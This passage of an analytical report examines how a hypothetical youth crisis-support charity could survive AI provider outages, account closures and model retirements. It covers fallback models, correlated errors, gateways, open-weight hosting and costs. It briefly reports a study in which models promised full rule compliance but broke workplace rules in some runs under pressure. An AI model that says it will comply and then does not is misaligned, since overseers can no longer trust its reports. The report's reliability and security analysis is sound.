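| Be My Eyes, 2023 | They lost descriptions of faces, then got them back | The provider's privacy measures |
| Kumma, 2025 | Sales stopped for about ten days, and the bear's answers later improved | Unsafe answers, then the provider's suspension |
| AI toys on Amazon, 2026 | Many toys became harder to buy | The shop's decision |
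| Moxie, 2024–25 | The robot lost its servers, and OpenMoxie offered a home replacement | A failed funding round |
| Woebot, 2025 | The app closed with two months' notice | The cost of regulation |
| Yara AI, 2025 | The app closed | Worries about clinical risk, plus a lack of money |
| Character.AI, 2026 | The service is due to continue, but without the accounts of under-18s | Bankruptcy, after lawsuits |

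Providers' decisions directly caused the disruption in two of the seven rows, but this is not an estimate of how often providers cause disruptions, because journalists wrote about these cases for being unusual or upsetting. Suppose that in one year providers' decisions disrupt 20 services and a lack of money closes 200. If journalists report half of the disruptions but only one closure in 50, the public record will contain ten disruptions and four closures. A reader would think providers were the main danger, although a lack of money had closed ten times as many services as providers had disrupted.

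The record could also understate the problem. A charity that has lost access to a model may keep quiet because it fears losing its funding or hopes the provider will change its mind. If a new model version makes a service slightly worse, its staff may not notice.

The toy tests have similar limits. Common Sense Media (2026) found that 27% of the answers it collected from AI toys were unsuitable for children, but it tested only three products, and its testers asked about sensitive subjects more often than a child would. Two of the seven toys PIRG tested failed. Even if PIRG had chosen the seven at random, the true share of toys that would fail could be anywhere from about 4% to 71% (95% confidence interval). A search for "AI toys" on Amazon returned more than 2,000 results in March 2026, according to a letter published by Senator Gillibrand's office (2026), though some were probably duplicates.

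OpenAI and other providers could supply one of the missing numbers, the count of suspended developers who serve children or people in distress. They know how many developers they suspend each year, and for how long, but they would also have to record which ones serve these groups.

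## Using several models: what fallback can and cannot protect

A service can prepare for trouble with its provider by arranging a fallback, as FoloToy did. The fallback can be another model, a script or a person, and each protects users from different failures.

### What happens when the usual model fails

Suppose a teenager has exchanged a dozen messages with the support service about fights at home, and the provider's servers fail as the next message arrives. The service's software has to detect the failure, choose a substitute model, pass the conversation to it, and later determine when to switch back to the original.

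Software can easily act on an error message from the provider, but if no reply comes, it must decide how long to wait. A five-second limit would throw away good but slow replies, while after a minute the teenager may have given up. Many systems also have a circuit breaker, a rule such as "after five failures in a minute, stop using this provider for a while". Only the first few users then wait for a request that is bound to fail.

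Error messages can mislead both customers and fallback software. OpenRouter (2026) describes two outages in February 2026 during which its gateway returned the error "User not found", although nothing was wrong with customers' accounts. Some customers spent the outage checking their own settings. Fallback software that took the error as a sign of a mistake in the service's settings would not have switched. OpenRouter has since changed the message to one that means the gateway is unavailable.

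The service must also decide whether a reply that the provider's filter has blocked counts as a failure. Sending the message to a second provider might get the teenager an answer, but it would also bypass a safeguard, so bringing in a counsellor is safer.

There are three main substitutes:

- A tested standby is one particular model that has passed the same tests as the usual one.
- An automatic router is software that picks one of many models for each request, according to price, speed or expected quality, and skips any that are not working.
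- A fixed reply is a message that staff wrote in advance, which gives a helpline number or connects the user to a person. It involves no AI.

If a service uses a gateway, the gateway's operator may choose the substitute model. During an incident on 1 March 2026, a small gateway redirected requests for OpenAI's GPT OSS models to an unnamed "alternative model", according to a copy of its status record in Pingoru's *AurInfer Labs incident* (2026). Its customers stayed online, but they may never have tested the substitute.

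Passing on the conversation is simple, because the app already sends the whole conversation with every request and can send the same text to another provider. Notes from earlier conversations need more care. *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?* (Goyal and Ray, 2026) compares four ways of storing such notes and recommends testing a new model on the old model's notes before switching. According to the summary of its results in *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (Kang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026), notes with fixed fields worked reliably after a change of model, but accuracy with condensed free-text notes rose or fell by 9 to 13 percentage points, depending on which model replaced the other. The support service should therefore record a disclosure of self-harm in a labelled field rather than in free text.

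Switching back to a provider too early can cause a second interruption, as it would have on 25 July 2026, when OpenAI's faulty update went out again after engineers had removed it. Moving all traffic back at once is also risky. In OpenRouter's outages, a store of recently used account data came back empty, so every request went to the main database and overwhelmed it. The share of failing requests rose from about 20% to 80–90%. The support service could send a few new conversations to the recovered provider first and leave existing ones with the standby until they end, which would spare those teenagers another change of model.

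### How much downtime a second provider prevents

A provider with 99.5% availability is down for 3.65 hours in an average month. If a second provider is equally reliable and the two fail independently, both are down at the same time for 0.005 × 0.005 of the month, or about 66 seconds.

But some events take down both. Reliability engineers often allow for this with a simple formula:

*U = βu + ((1 − β)u)²*

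Here *u* is the share of time that each provider is down, β (beta) is the share of that downtime whose cause also takes down the other provider, and *U* is the share of time that both are down. The first term covers common causes, and the second covers separate failures that happen to overlap. If *u* is 0.005 and β is 0.1, *U* is 0.0005 + 0.0045², or about 0.00052. That is about 23 minutes a month.

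| Share of downtime with a common cause (β) | Both providers down, per month |
|---|---|
| 0 | 66 seconds |
| 1% | 3 minutes |
| 10% | 23 minutes |
| 30% | 66 minutes |
| 100% | 3.65 hours |

When β is 10%, common causes account for about 22 of the 23 minutes. The support service would therefore gain more from a standby that shares no data centre or cloud company with its usual provider than from one with a slightly better reliability record.

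The 10% is an assumption, and customers have little information to improve it. Claude and Grok failed within minutes of each other on 3 September 2026. The analyst Charlie Dai said in ITPro's *Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call* that businesses cannot accurately assess such risks unless somebody establishes the common cause.

A standby would cut the support service's interrupted conversations from 50 a month to about five, and its interrupted crisis conversations from one a month to roughly one every ten months. This assumes that the software switches instantly and that the standby's provider has enough capacity for everyone else switching at the same time.

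### Continuing another model's conversation

A standby model that takes over after twelve messages has to continue from replies it did not write. *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (Khraishi, Zafar and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of such a switch with nine models from several companies, using 200 conversations from each of two tests. One model wrote every reply except the last, and another wrote the last one. The study compared the result with a conversation that the second model had conducted alone.

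In the first test, the user added new instructions in each of three turns, and the final reply had to satisfy all of them. When one model took over from another, the success rate changed by between −8 and +13 percentage points. The largest gain came when GPT-5 nano, a small model, finished conversations started by the much stronger Claude Sonnet 4.5. The largest loss came when Claude Haiku 4.5 took over from GPT-5 nano. Of the 72 pairings, 18 showed a statistically significant change; chance alone would produce about four.

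The second test used questions about a passage of text, and 16 of the 72 pairings changed significantly. The new model always had the passage in front of it, yet it sometimes stayed consistent with its predecessor's answers instead of checking the text again. This could be dangerous in a support conversation, where the standby might treat a remark about tablets as a joke because the first model had. Khraishi and colleagues did not test crisis conversations, so their results give a reason to test handoffs but do not show that they fail.

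On the passage questions, OpenAI's GPT-5 models could replace one another with almost no effect. A backup model from the same company may therefore take over more smoothly, but it is also more likely to be down at the same time as the main model.

Whether a standby model should get the full history of a task may depend on whether it is weaker or stronger than the model it replaces. *The Handoff Tax* (Ganz, Nacson and colleagues, 2026) tested this in 58,000 runs on programming tasks. Weaker models taking over from stronger ones did better with the history. In the Claude pair, the weaker model solved 65.6% of tasks with it and 60.9% without it. Stronger models taking over from weaker ones did worse with the history. In the GPT pair, the stronger model solved 67.5% of tasks with it and 79.7% without it.

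A support service should pass the conversation history to the standby model, whichever model is stronger. A programming model without the history can still read the files the previous model edited, but counselling leaves nothing except the conversation. Without it, the standby would have no record that a teenager had already disclosed a suicide plan.

### Why a router is a poor choice for a crisis service

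A router can cause many such handoffs in one conversation. According to *MultiTurnRoute* (2026), existing single-turn routers all assess each message separately. Such a router might send the message "yes, all of them" to a cheap model because it looks easy on its own, even if the teenager is answering a question about how many tablets they have taken. Newer routers take the conversation into account, and a service could also set a router to keep one model for a whole conversation.

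Fallback is also hard to test. A service that routes between five models would have to test each model and the 20 possible handoffs from one to another.

The benefit may also be small. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) built four routers to choose among 15 models on a mixture of general questions. The best model alone answered 90.1% correctly and the best router 90.6%, a difference well within the margin of error. When Chen asked GPT-5 mini to route the questions, it chose the same top model every time. Routers can still save money on easy requests, but the support service would risk changing models during a crisis to save part of a 33p cost.

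### Do instructions work on another model?

The support service wrote its instructions for one model, and a standby model may respond to them differently. In *PromptBridge*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) searched for the best instructions for several models on programming tests, then tried one model's instructions on another. Llama 3.1 70B scored 68.7% with the best instructions for GPT-5, compared with 79.5% with instructions tailored to Llama. The stronger o3 scored 92.3% with GPT-4o's best instructions, compared with 98.4% with its own.

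Other tests found less harm from moving instructions between models. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) moved instructions between 11 models on a reasoning test and found an average loss of 1.4%. In *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026), borrowed instructions improved the receiving model's results in 31 of 49 pairings and made them worse in 16. These findings are compatible with Wang and colleagues' because borrowed instructions can be better than basic ones and still be worse than instructions tailored to the model.

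Companies that have moved live products report that most of the old instructions still work. Tursio, which makes software for searching business databases, tested two newer models with the instructions it had used for GPT-4. *Prompt Migration* (Tripathi, Nema and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-4.1 passed 98% of the tests and GPT-4.5 passed 97.3%. The newer models often missed things the instructions had only implied. GPT-4.1 passed every test after Tursio rewrote the instructions to state these things explicitly. Tursio's first migration took a couple of months, and later ones took a couple of weeks.

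A 2% failure rate is tolerable in a database search because the user can search again. In the support service, it could mean four mishandled crises a month if crisis conversations failed at the same rate. An instruction such as "take talk of self-harm seriously" might have led the old model to ask directly about suicide, while a model that interprets instructions more literally might only express concern. The service should therefore include "ask directly about suicide" in its instructions, even if its present model already does so without being told.

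A fallback model may also fail to produce output in the format the software needs. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* describes a live customer service system that handles 5.3 million chats a month. Its old instructions worked surprisingly well on other models, but two candidates had to be dropped because they could not reliably produce the required format. Adding examples to the instructions fixed the problem in a third. *A Framework for Prompt Optimization and Translation Across Foundation Models* also found that the meaning of instructions carried over reliably but rules about format did not. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* adds that shorter instructions that focus on the desired result usually suit that model better than detailed procedures, so even switching between models from the same company may require rewriting the instructions.

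Asking a fallback model whether it will follow the rules reveals almost nothing about how it will behave. Kang and colleagues gave three open-weight models the same description of a rule-abiding assistant and the same record of past decisions, then put them under pressure to break workplace rules. The models' answers promised strong compliance in all 5,760 runs. With the description and record, actual compliance ranged from 93.8% to 97.1%. Adding these materials raised compliance by 5.8 percentage points in Google's Gemma 4 but had no clear effect on the other two models. Text that makes one model more compliant can therefore have little effect on its fallback, and the only way to find out is to test the fallback's behavior.

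### When models make the same mistakes

Fallback can keep a service running during an outage by switching to a standby model, but it starts only when the software detects a failure. A model that fails to recognise a user's suicidal thoughts still produces a fluent reply and no error message, so the standby doesn't take over. Even if the standby is already running because of an outage, it may miss the same disclosure.

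Models from different companies can make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, using existing records of multiple-choice answers. One set covered 71 models and 14,042 questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the three wrong answers. In another set, of 349 models, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company made more similar mistakes, but accurate models also tended to share mistakes when they came from different companies.

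Later studies mostly agree, though the size of the overlap depends on the task:

- In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.
- *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The correlation between their errors averaged 0.77, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Human forecasters typically score between 0.1 and 0.3.
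- *The ORCA Benchmark* (2025) gave five models 500 everyday calculations and found correlations of 0.38 to 0.65, so a second model would have caught some of the first one's mistakes.

One likely reason is that the companies use similar methods. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) points out that they train on overlapping public text, sometimes start from the same underlying models, and check their work with the same tests. If public text contains little of the slang British teenagers use for self-harm, every company's model may understand it poorly.

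The support service could have a second model read every message and alert a counsellor if either model detected a crisis. This is a check rather than a fallback, and shared mistakes limit its value. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models make the same mistake:

*p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))*

Here *p₁* and *p₂* are the models' error rates and ρ (rho) is the correlation between their errors. Suppose each model misses 1% of crises. The usual model then misses 24 of the service's 2,400 crisis conversations a year. If the errors were independent, both models would miss the same conversation about once every four years. With a correlation of 0.25, which Gorbett and colleagues found when models judged whether statements were true, both would miss about six of the same conversations a year.

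Catching 18 of 24 missed crises would still be a large improvement and would probably help more teenagers than a standby used only during an outage. But running both models could nearly double the £40,000 model bill, and false alarms from both would take up counsellors' time. The correlation for missed crises could be higher or lower than 0.25.

Choosing a model from another family protects against shared errors less than one might expect. Gorbett and colleagues compared 15 open-weight models by reading their judgements from their internal activity. Errors were less correlated between models from different families (0.26) than between models from the same family (0.36). But the share of false statements that both models accepted was only slightly lower for different families, at 8.9% compared with 9.8%, and with another way of reading the models it was slightly higher. The models' individual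 accuracy mattered more than whether they came from the same family.

Adding many more models does not remove the hardest cases. Chen gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers, and every model failed on 17 of them, or 5.2%. Correlations between pairs of models had predicted that all of them would fail on about 2.3%. Seventeen problems are too few for a precise estimate, but the result suggests that all models fail on some questions, and no method of choosing among their answers can help with those.

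Voting has mixed results. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* describes an experiment in which a majority vote among three AI-written programs cut average failures from about 387 to 131. In the Colombian law test, however, a vote among 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. Chen cites research showing that combining models helps only when they are of similar quality, which may explain the difference. A crisis service has no reason to let a majority decide, because one model's warning is enough reason to call a counsellor.

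These experiments used questions with definite answers, but safety tests such as Aquilina and colleagues' have found much larger differences between models. The support service could compare its two candidates on the same staged conversations, but a model with a 1% miss rate would miss only about three of 300 ordinary crises, too few to measure how often both models miss the same ones. A smaller set of difficult conversations, using slang, jokes and private codes, would reveal more.

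### The gateway and the extra companies involved

A gateway can fail even when every model is working. OpenRouter's two outages lasted 38 and 35 minutes and were caused by a fault in another company's software, which OpenRouter used to look up account keys. Because some requests still got through, the two outages were equivalent to about 54 minutes of complete failure. That is more than twice the 23 minutes a month that both providers would be down in the earlier example. A service that reached both its usual model and its standby through OpenRouter would have lost both. OpenRouter mistakenly blamed the first outage on an attack that was happening at the same time, which delayed the repair and allowed the second outage.

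A service can run gateway software itself, but this has risks too. On 24 March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM, a widely used gateway program. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says these versions appeared designed to steal access keys, cloud credentials and database passwords. The company believes the attack began with Trivy, a security scanner it used to check its releases. It says the malicious versions were available for about 40 minutes, but NHS Digital's *LiteLLM PyPI Package Compromise* (2026) gives a period of nearly three hours. A service checking whether it was affected should use the longer period.

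A gateway normally holds the keys to every provider, so one theft can force a service to replace the keys for its usual model and its standby on the same day. Services that had set their software to install a particular older version were safe, as were those using LiteLLM's official packaged gateway. A small service with only two providers could avoid a gateway by writing a short program that tries one and then the other.

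Each additional provider also receives some of what teenagers write about abuse, illness and self-harm. The service has to check how each provider stores the data, sign a contract with that provider and tell users that it is involved. The company behind the customer service system described above rejected many models over bias, licences or data storage location before testing the quality of their answers. A standby provider used only during outages would receive about 600 of the support service's 120,000 conversations a year. A router could spread all 120,000 among several companies, and an outside gateway would handle every one.

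### A design for the support service

A fully tested standby would be expensive for a service of this size. It would save about 540 conversations a year from interruption, 11 of them with a teenager in crisis. The first round of tests would cost £60,000, and retesting after yearly model retirements would cost £40,000 a year. Retesting alone would cost about £74 for each conversation saved.

The usual provider would be down for about 44 hours a year. Paying a counsellor £50 an hour to cover them would cost £2,200, plus an on-call allowance. About 14 teenagers would start a conversation in an average hour, too many for one counsellor, but only one in 50 would be in crisis. The fixed reply should therefore say that the automatic service is not working, give a helpline number and ask whether the teenager is in danger now. Anyone who says yes or doesn't answer should go to the front of the counsellor's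 queue.

This is the best first defence for a small organisation. It works during an outage, after an account closure or when a gateway fails, and it does not share the model's blind spots. But most of the other teenagers get a message instead of a conversation, which is acceptable for an hour or two but not for the weeks it could take to replace a provider that had closed the service's account.

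For that longer loss, the service should keep a partly tested reserve model. It could open an account with a second company that uses different data centres, and run its 300 existing crisis conversations on one of that company's models. The only cost would be the clinicians' reading time, about £7,500. The reserve would stay switched off during short outages. If the service lost its usual provider, clinicians could finish the remaining tests in days or weeks instead of starting from nothing. The reserve would also be a possible replacement when the provider retires the usual model. A model on the service's own computers could also serve as the reserve, though it would involve other work.

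A fully tested standby that switches on automatically makes more sense for a service ten times as large, because the same tests would then cost about £7 for each conversation saved.

A service of any size should store the fixed reply in the app itself, so that it appears even when the service's servers are down. Staff can rehearse an outage by disconnecting the model for ten minutes on a quiet morning and checking that the reply appears and the counsellor's phone rings.

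## Open-weight models as a way out

A fallback limits the damage when a provider fails or closes an account. An open-weight model can make a service more independent, because the model's developer cannot switch off a copy the service has already downloaded. How much independence the service gains depends on who runs that copy.

### Running a model and renting one

A service that self-hosts controls the machine that runs the model, whether it owns the machine or rents it by the hour. Its staff install the model, choose the software that runs it and decide when to change either. With rented hosting, another company does this work and usually charges by the token, as OpenAI does for its own models. The two arrangements leave the service with different dependencies, although people often call both "using an open model".

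| Dependence | Self-hosting | Rented hosting |
|---|---|---|
| Forced retirement | Removed | The host can drop the version, but another host may still offer it |
| Changed usage rules | Only the licence applies | The host's rules apply too |
| Price per token | Removed, but the service pays for machines | The host sets it, and the service can move |
| Hardware | The service must buy or rent it | The host provides it |
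| Future releases | Still up to the developer | Still up to the developer |
| Skilled staff | The service needs its own | The host employs most of them |

The main advantage of renting hosting for an open-weight model over using a closed model is that several companies can offer the same version. More than one cloud company may also sell a closed model, but its developer can retire it everywhere.

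On the evening of 13 August 2026, the Chinese developer DeepSeek announced new prices for its V4-Pro model, effective 17 August. The price of a million output tokens at busy times rose from 6 yuan to 27, according to *开源“围剿”闭源，中国大模型掀翻硅谷定价逻辑* (吕, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai. DeepSeek had warned that prices would rise, but customers had only about three days to react to the actual figures. A service that hosted the model itself would have paid nothing extra, and a customer of DeepSeek's own API could have looked for another host.

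The licence can still affect a service that rents a model from a host. 吕 reports that the licence for Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, requires hosts with revenue above $20 million over 12 months to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot. In August, Moonshot was seeking up to 30% of what Microsoft, Amazon and Google would earn from hosting K3, according to Global Times' *US cloud giants in talks to host China’s Kimi K3* (2026). A host that gave up 30% of its K3 revenue would have to charge 43% more to keep the same income. The invented support service would owe Moonshot nothing directly, but its host might pass on the cost.

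A service that hosts its own model still depends on hardware. TrustList's *Ergo launch* reports that even the most compressed version of Ergo, an open-weight model Amazon released on 1 December 2026, is a 626-gigabyte download. Amazon optimised Ergo for its own chips, and Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026) quotes a TechCrunch report that it was unclear how easily other companies could initially run it.

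### The same model from different hosts

*When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) measures how much hosts differ. It uses sampled request records, list prices and speed measurements from October to December 2025, collected through AI Ping, a Chinese gateway that listed 29 providers. About 89% of the requests came from within China, so the results may not apply to hosts in Britain.

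The DeepSeek-V3/R1 family received 32% of customers' requests to the 16 model families compared, and the top five families received 87%. This concentration is equivalent to an equal split among about five families. Customers could also easily find popular models at other providers, since 23 of the 29 providers offered DeepSeek-V3/R1.

Older versions such as Qwen2.5-72B remained in use after newer ones came out. Li and colleagues suggest that customers are keeping versions they have already tested, though a three-month sample cannot prove this. If they are right, a support service that chose a popular model would have a reasonable chance of finding a host for it several years later.

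For popular models, most hosts charged within 5% of the developer's own price. They are not required to stay this close, but if they do, a price rise like DeepSeek's could spread to other hosts, and services would save little by switching.

Speed varied far more than price. Some hosts were slow on fewer than 0.3% of replies, even though they handled more than a million requests, while others were slow on close to 5%. The invented support service calls its model 40 times in a conversation. If slow replies came at random, a teenager would encounter at least one slow reply in 11% of conversations at the lower rate and in 87% at the higher rate. Li and colleagues do not publish the delay that counted as slow, so it's hard to know how many of these teenagers would give up waiting.

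Some hosts also returned the code for a successful request when a request had failed, with either no text or an error message in the reply. Fallback software that checked only the code would not switch to another model, and the teenager might see a blank message. The service's software should check that every reply contains usable text.

Hosts also differed in how much text they accepted. This should rarely affect the support service, which sends about 4,500 tokens at a time, but it could affect a service that sends a patient's full history. Among 18 hosts tested for compatibility, an average of 12.2 per model accepted requests in OpenAI's format and 3.6 accepted requests in Anthropic's. A service whose software uses OpenAI's format can therefore move between more hosts.

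Li and colleagues calculate that choosing among hosts of one model, Qwen3-32B, cut the cost of about 1.5 million requests by 38% compared with official prices. Several of them work for the company behind AI Ping, which benefits when customers want help choosing a host. They did not check whether the cheaper hosts' replies were as good.

### Catching a host that substitutes another model

A host might advertise one model but run a smaller one, or save memory by storing the model's parameters less precisely (quantisation). *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tests how well checks can catch simulated dishonest hosts. It does not measure how often real hosts cheat.

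| Check | What it can catch | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the model who made it | A model from another family | A hidden instruction can make it give a false name |
| Train software to recognise its writing | About 98% accuracy between different models in earlier research | 49–52% accuracy for quantised versions, no better than guessing |
| Compare many replies statistically | Complete substitution of some larger models | Fails when the host substitutes only some replies |
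| Give it a standard exam | A much weaker model | Quantised versions often score almost the same |
| Compare token probabilities | Even small changes to the parameters | Needs a trusted copy and a host that reveals the probabilities |

The statistical check compares a host's replies with replies from a trusted copy of the model. Cai and colleagues set it to raise a false alarm 5% of the time. When a quantised version produced 20% of the replies, the check still raised an alarm only about 5% of the time, no more often than if there had been no substitution. If a host substituted 20% of a support service's replies, about eight of the 40 replies in each conversation would come from the quantised version, and the service would have no good way to find out.

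A dishonest host could also recognise well-known exam questions and send only those to the genuine model. The support service's private test conversations would be harder to recognise, which is a good reason not to publish them.

Honest hosts can also look suspicious. Cai and colleagues sent 100 prompts to several hosts with random word choice turned off, and the replies never fully matched those from their own copies of the models. Different chips and software can cause such differences, so a mismatch alone doesn't prove that a host cheated.

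Secure hardware offers a stronger guarantee, because some recent Nvidia chips can certify which software and model are running, and the customer can check the certificate. In a test with a small Llama model and 64 simultaneous requests, this protection reduced tokens per second by less than 3%, but the first token took 16% longer to arrive. Customers who rely on the certificate have to trust the chip maker instead of the host. The host also has to offer the feature, and a charity spending £20,000 a year is unlikely to persuade a host to add it.

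A quantised model may suit the support service if it passes the 300 staged crises, which test whatever version the host is running that week. The risk is that the host changes the model afterwards. Hourly checks of token probabilities could detect a change cheaply if the host reveals those probabilities, but in March 2025 Amazon's hosting platform, Bedrock, did not. Without them, the service could repeat a few dozen difficult conversations each month. A self-hosting service avoids the problem because its own staff choose the model file.

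### How far open models trail

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares models on an index of general ability and finds the day a publicly available closed model first reached each open-weight model's score. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 337 points, compared with 368 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. A closed model had first reached Kimi's score 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Ergo, had 323 points and was 177 days behind.

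Other measures give similar results. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) cites an average gap of about four months, while Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, finds a longer gap for cybersecurity.

The gap between open-weight and closed models depends on the task. Amazon (2026) published scores for Ergo and 12 other models. On GDPval-AA, a test of professional work, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 89.0, between GPT-6 Astra at 87.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 at 90.8. On Amazon's own test of very long tasks, Kimi scored 13.1 and Ergo 20.5, far below Claude Fable 5.2 at 72.6.

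A support conversation is probably more like the professional work than like a programming task that takes many hours. A service that would have been satisfied with the best closed model of six months ago has little reason to reject open-weight models for lack of general ability.

### Who makes them, and whether they will continue

Chinese companies make most of the popular open-weight models. In August 2026, eight of the ten models that processed the most tokens on the OpenRouter gateway had open weights, and Chinese companies had built seven of them, according to Mozilla. The leading Chinese developers include Moonshot, DeepSeek, Alibaba, MiniMax and Z.ai. Amazon, Meta and Nvidia in the United States and Mistral in France also release open-weight models.

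Developers have recently released the weights of more of their strong models. In August, Alibaba released the weights of a top-tier model for the first time, according to 吕. Moonshot followed in November with Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). Ergo was Amazon's first open-weight release.

Developers can change their minds about releasing weights, as Meta has. It promoted open models from 2023, moved towards closed ones, and returned to open releases in August 2026. In October it released its most capable model, Muse Wonder, without the weights. Three days later it published the weights of another model, Muse Spark Open, according to Patience (2026), in *Patience on AI*. A service that had planned on always running Meta's best model itself could not have done so with Muse Wonder.

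Governments could also interrupt the supply of open-weight models. On 16 October, China published a draft that would add 40 technologies, 23 of them related to AI, to its list of prohibited and restricted exports, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) cites a social media account affiliated with Chinese state television, which said the draft would cover transferring the technology abroad or running it on foreign servers, but not foreign customers' use of Chinese models through an API. DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed a registration process for releasing models openly and licensing them overseas, so the rules may slow releases without stopping them.

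If China adopts the draft, a British charity might find it easier to use a Chinese company's API than to download that company's next model. Any copy the charity had already downloaded would keep working, but it would depend on the developer, and perhaps on the Chinese government, for a better model.

### Crisis and child safety

A model's general ability is a poor guide to how it behaves in a crisis, and the available safety comparisons do not consistently favour open or closed models. In Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues' test of replies about self-harm, the open-weight DeepSeek V3.2 and Llama 4 Scout were less safe than the best closed model, GPT-5 nano, but much safer than the worst, Grok 4 Fast.

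In Aquilina and colleagues' simulations, the open-weight Llama 3.3 70B endorsed delusions far more often than the closed models Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5. But Llama 3.3 is considerably older than GPT-5.5, so its age may explain more of the difference than its open weights do.

The evidence on children is even weaker. The toy Kumma gave dangerous answers with both GPT-4o and a Mistral model, but one toy with poor safeguards cannot show which model is safer for children.

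None of these tests included Kimi K3.1 Pro or Ergo, and the scores that Amazon published with Ergo are for coding, science and professional work. The support service would have to find out for itself how either model responds to a suicidal teenager. It could start with the hardest of its staged conversations and reject a bad candidate within a day.

Whoever runs the model also has to provide the safeguards around it. A downloaded model may still refuse some requests because of its training, but OpenAI does not monitor its traffic and cannot stop its replies. A self-hosting service needs its own filters for messages and replies, a way to alert counsellors, secure records and someone to install security updates. Alongside already had much of this in 2024, so it would have had less to build than a service that relied on its provider's filters.

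A service that rents hosting has to ask which of these jobs the host does. Hosts may add their own safety filters, as Li and colleagues note, so two hosts of the same model could block different messages about self-harm.

This responsibility gives a careful service useful freedom. A counselling charity could let its model talk more frankly about self-harm than a provider's filter would permit, with a counsellor ready to take over. But a careless company would have the same freedom. If FoloToy had run Kumma's model on its own computers, OpenAI could not have suspended its access, and only shops, regulators or bad publicity could have stopped the sales.

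### A model that stays the same

A service that keeps the same model can rely on its test results for longer and postpone revalidation until it has the money and staff. If the support service tested a new model every two years instead of every year, at £40,000 a time, it would save an average of £20,000 a year. It could also keep the old model running throughout the tests, which a provider's retirement date might not allow.

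But the model also keeps its faults. A service that froze a model as slow to recognise danger as GPT-4o would keep missing some crises that newer models caught. Teenagers' slang changes, and a model trained in 2026 may not understand what they write in 2029. Staff can add new phrases to the instructions, but Aquilina and colleagues' experiments show that instructions alone may not fix a deeper weakness.

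A self-hosted model's behaviour can still change. The service has to update the software around the model to fix security faults, and Cai and colleagues found that different versions of this software, and different chips, slightly changed the probabilities of the words a model chose. Such a small change probably does not justify £40,000 of testing, but the service should retest the model on some crisis conversations after each major update.

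A rule for replacing the model would prevent most of the harm from delay. The service could test a newer model every two years, and sooner if clinicians find a serious fault that better instructions do not fix.

### What each arrangement would cost

The support service handles 120,000 conversations a year, sending 21.6 billion tokens to the model and receiving 0.96 billion. This costs £40,000 with GPT-6.2 Sol. Amazon charges $1 per million tokens sent to Ergo and $3 per million received, according to TrustList. At those prices, the same traffic would cost $24,480, or about £18,500.

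These are list prices, without discounts for repeated text. The other figures are assumptions:

- A server large enough for Ergo has eight powerful graphics chips and rents for £20 an hour, or £175,200 a year. The service needs two, so that one can take over if the other fails.
- A small open-weight model fits on one such chip, which rents for £2.50 an hour, or £21,900 a year. The service again needs two.
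- An engineer costs £80,000 a year, including overheads. A closed model takes a tenth of the engineer's time, a rented open-weight model a fifth because the service must add its own filters, and self-hosting half.
- Revalidation costs £40,000 a year with the closed model and averages £20,000 with the open-weight ones.

| Yearly cost | GPT-6.2 Sol through the API | Ergo, rented by the token | Ergo, self-hosted | Small model, self-hosted |
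|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens or machines | £40,000 | £18,500 | £350,400 | £43,800 |
| Engineer | £8,000 | £16,000 | £40,000 | £40,000 |
| Revalidation | £40,000 | £20,000 | £20,000 | £20,000 |
| Total | £88,000 | £54,500 | £410,400 | £103,800 |

Renting Ergo is the cheapest option at this size, provided the model passes the service's tests. It would save £33,500 a year, so the service would recover a £60,000 switching cost within 22 months. If the service ran Ergo itself, it would pay more than seven times as much, mostly because the servers would be idle much of the time.

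Self-hosting becomes cheaper when there are enough conversations to share its fixed costs. If *F* is the yearly fixed cost of self-hosting, *f* the fixed cost of the alternative and *p* the alternative's token cost per conversation, the break-even number of conversations is:

*n = (F − f)/p*

For GPT-6.2 Sol, *f* is £48,000 and *p* is 33.3p. For rented Ergo, *f* is £36,000 and *p* is 15.5p.

| Self-hosted model | Conversations a year to beat GPT-6.2 Sol | Conversations a year to beat rented Ergo |
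|---|---|---|
| Ergo on two servers | 1.09 million | 2.42 million |
| Small model on two chips | 167,000 | 439,000 |

The service would therefore need about nine times its present traffic before running Ergo cost less than paying OpenAI, and about 20 times before it cost less than renting Ergo. These figures assume that the machines can handle the extra conversations, including the evening peak. If they cannot, the service will need more machines and both break-even points will rise.

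The break-even point depends heavily on the rental price of the servers. At half the assumed price, self-hosted Ergo would break even at about 560,000 conversations against GPT-6.2 Sol and 1.29 million against rented Ergo.

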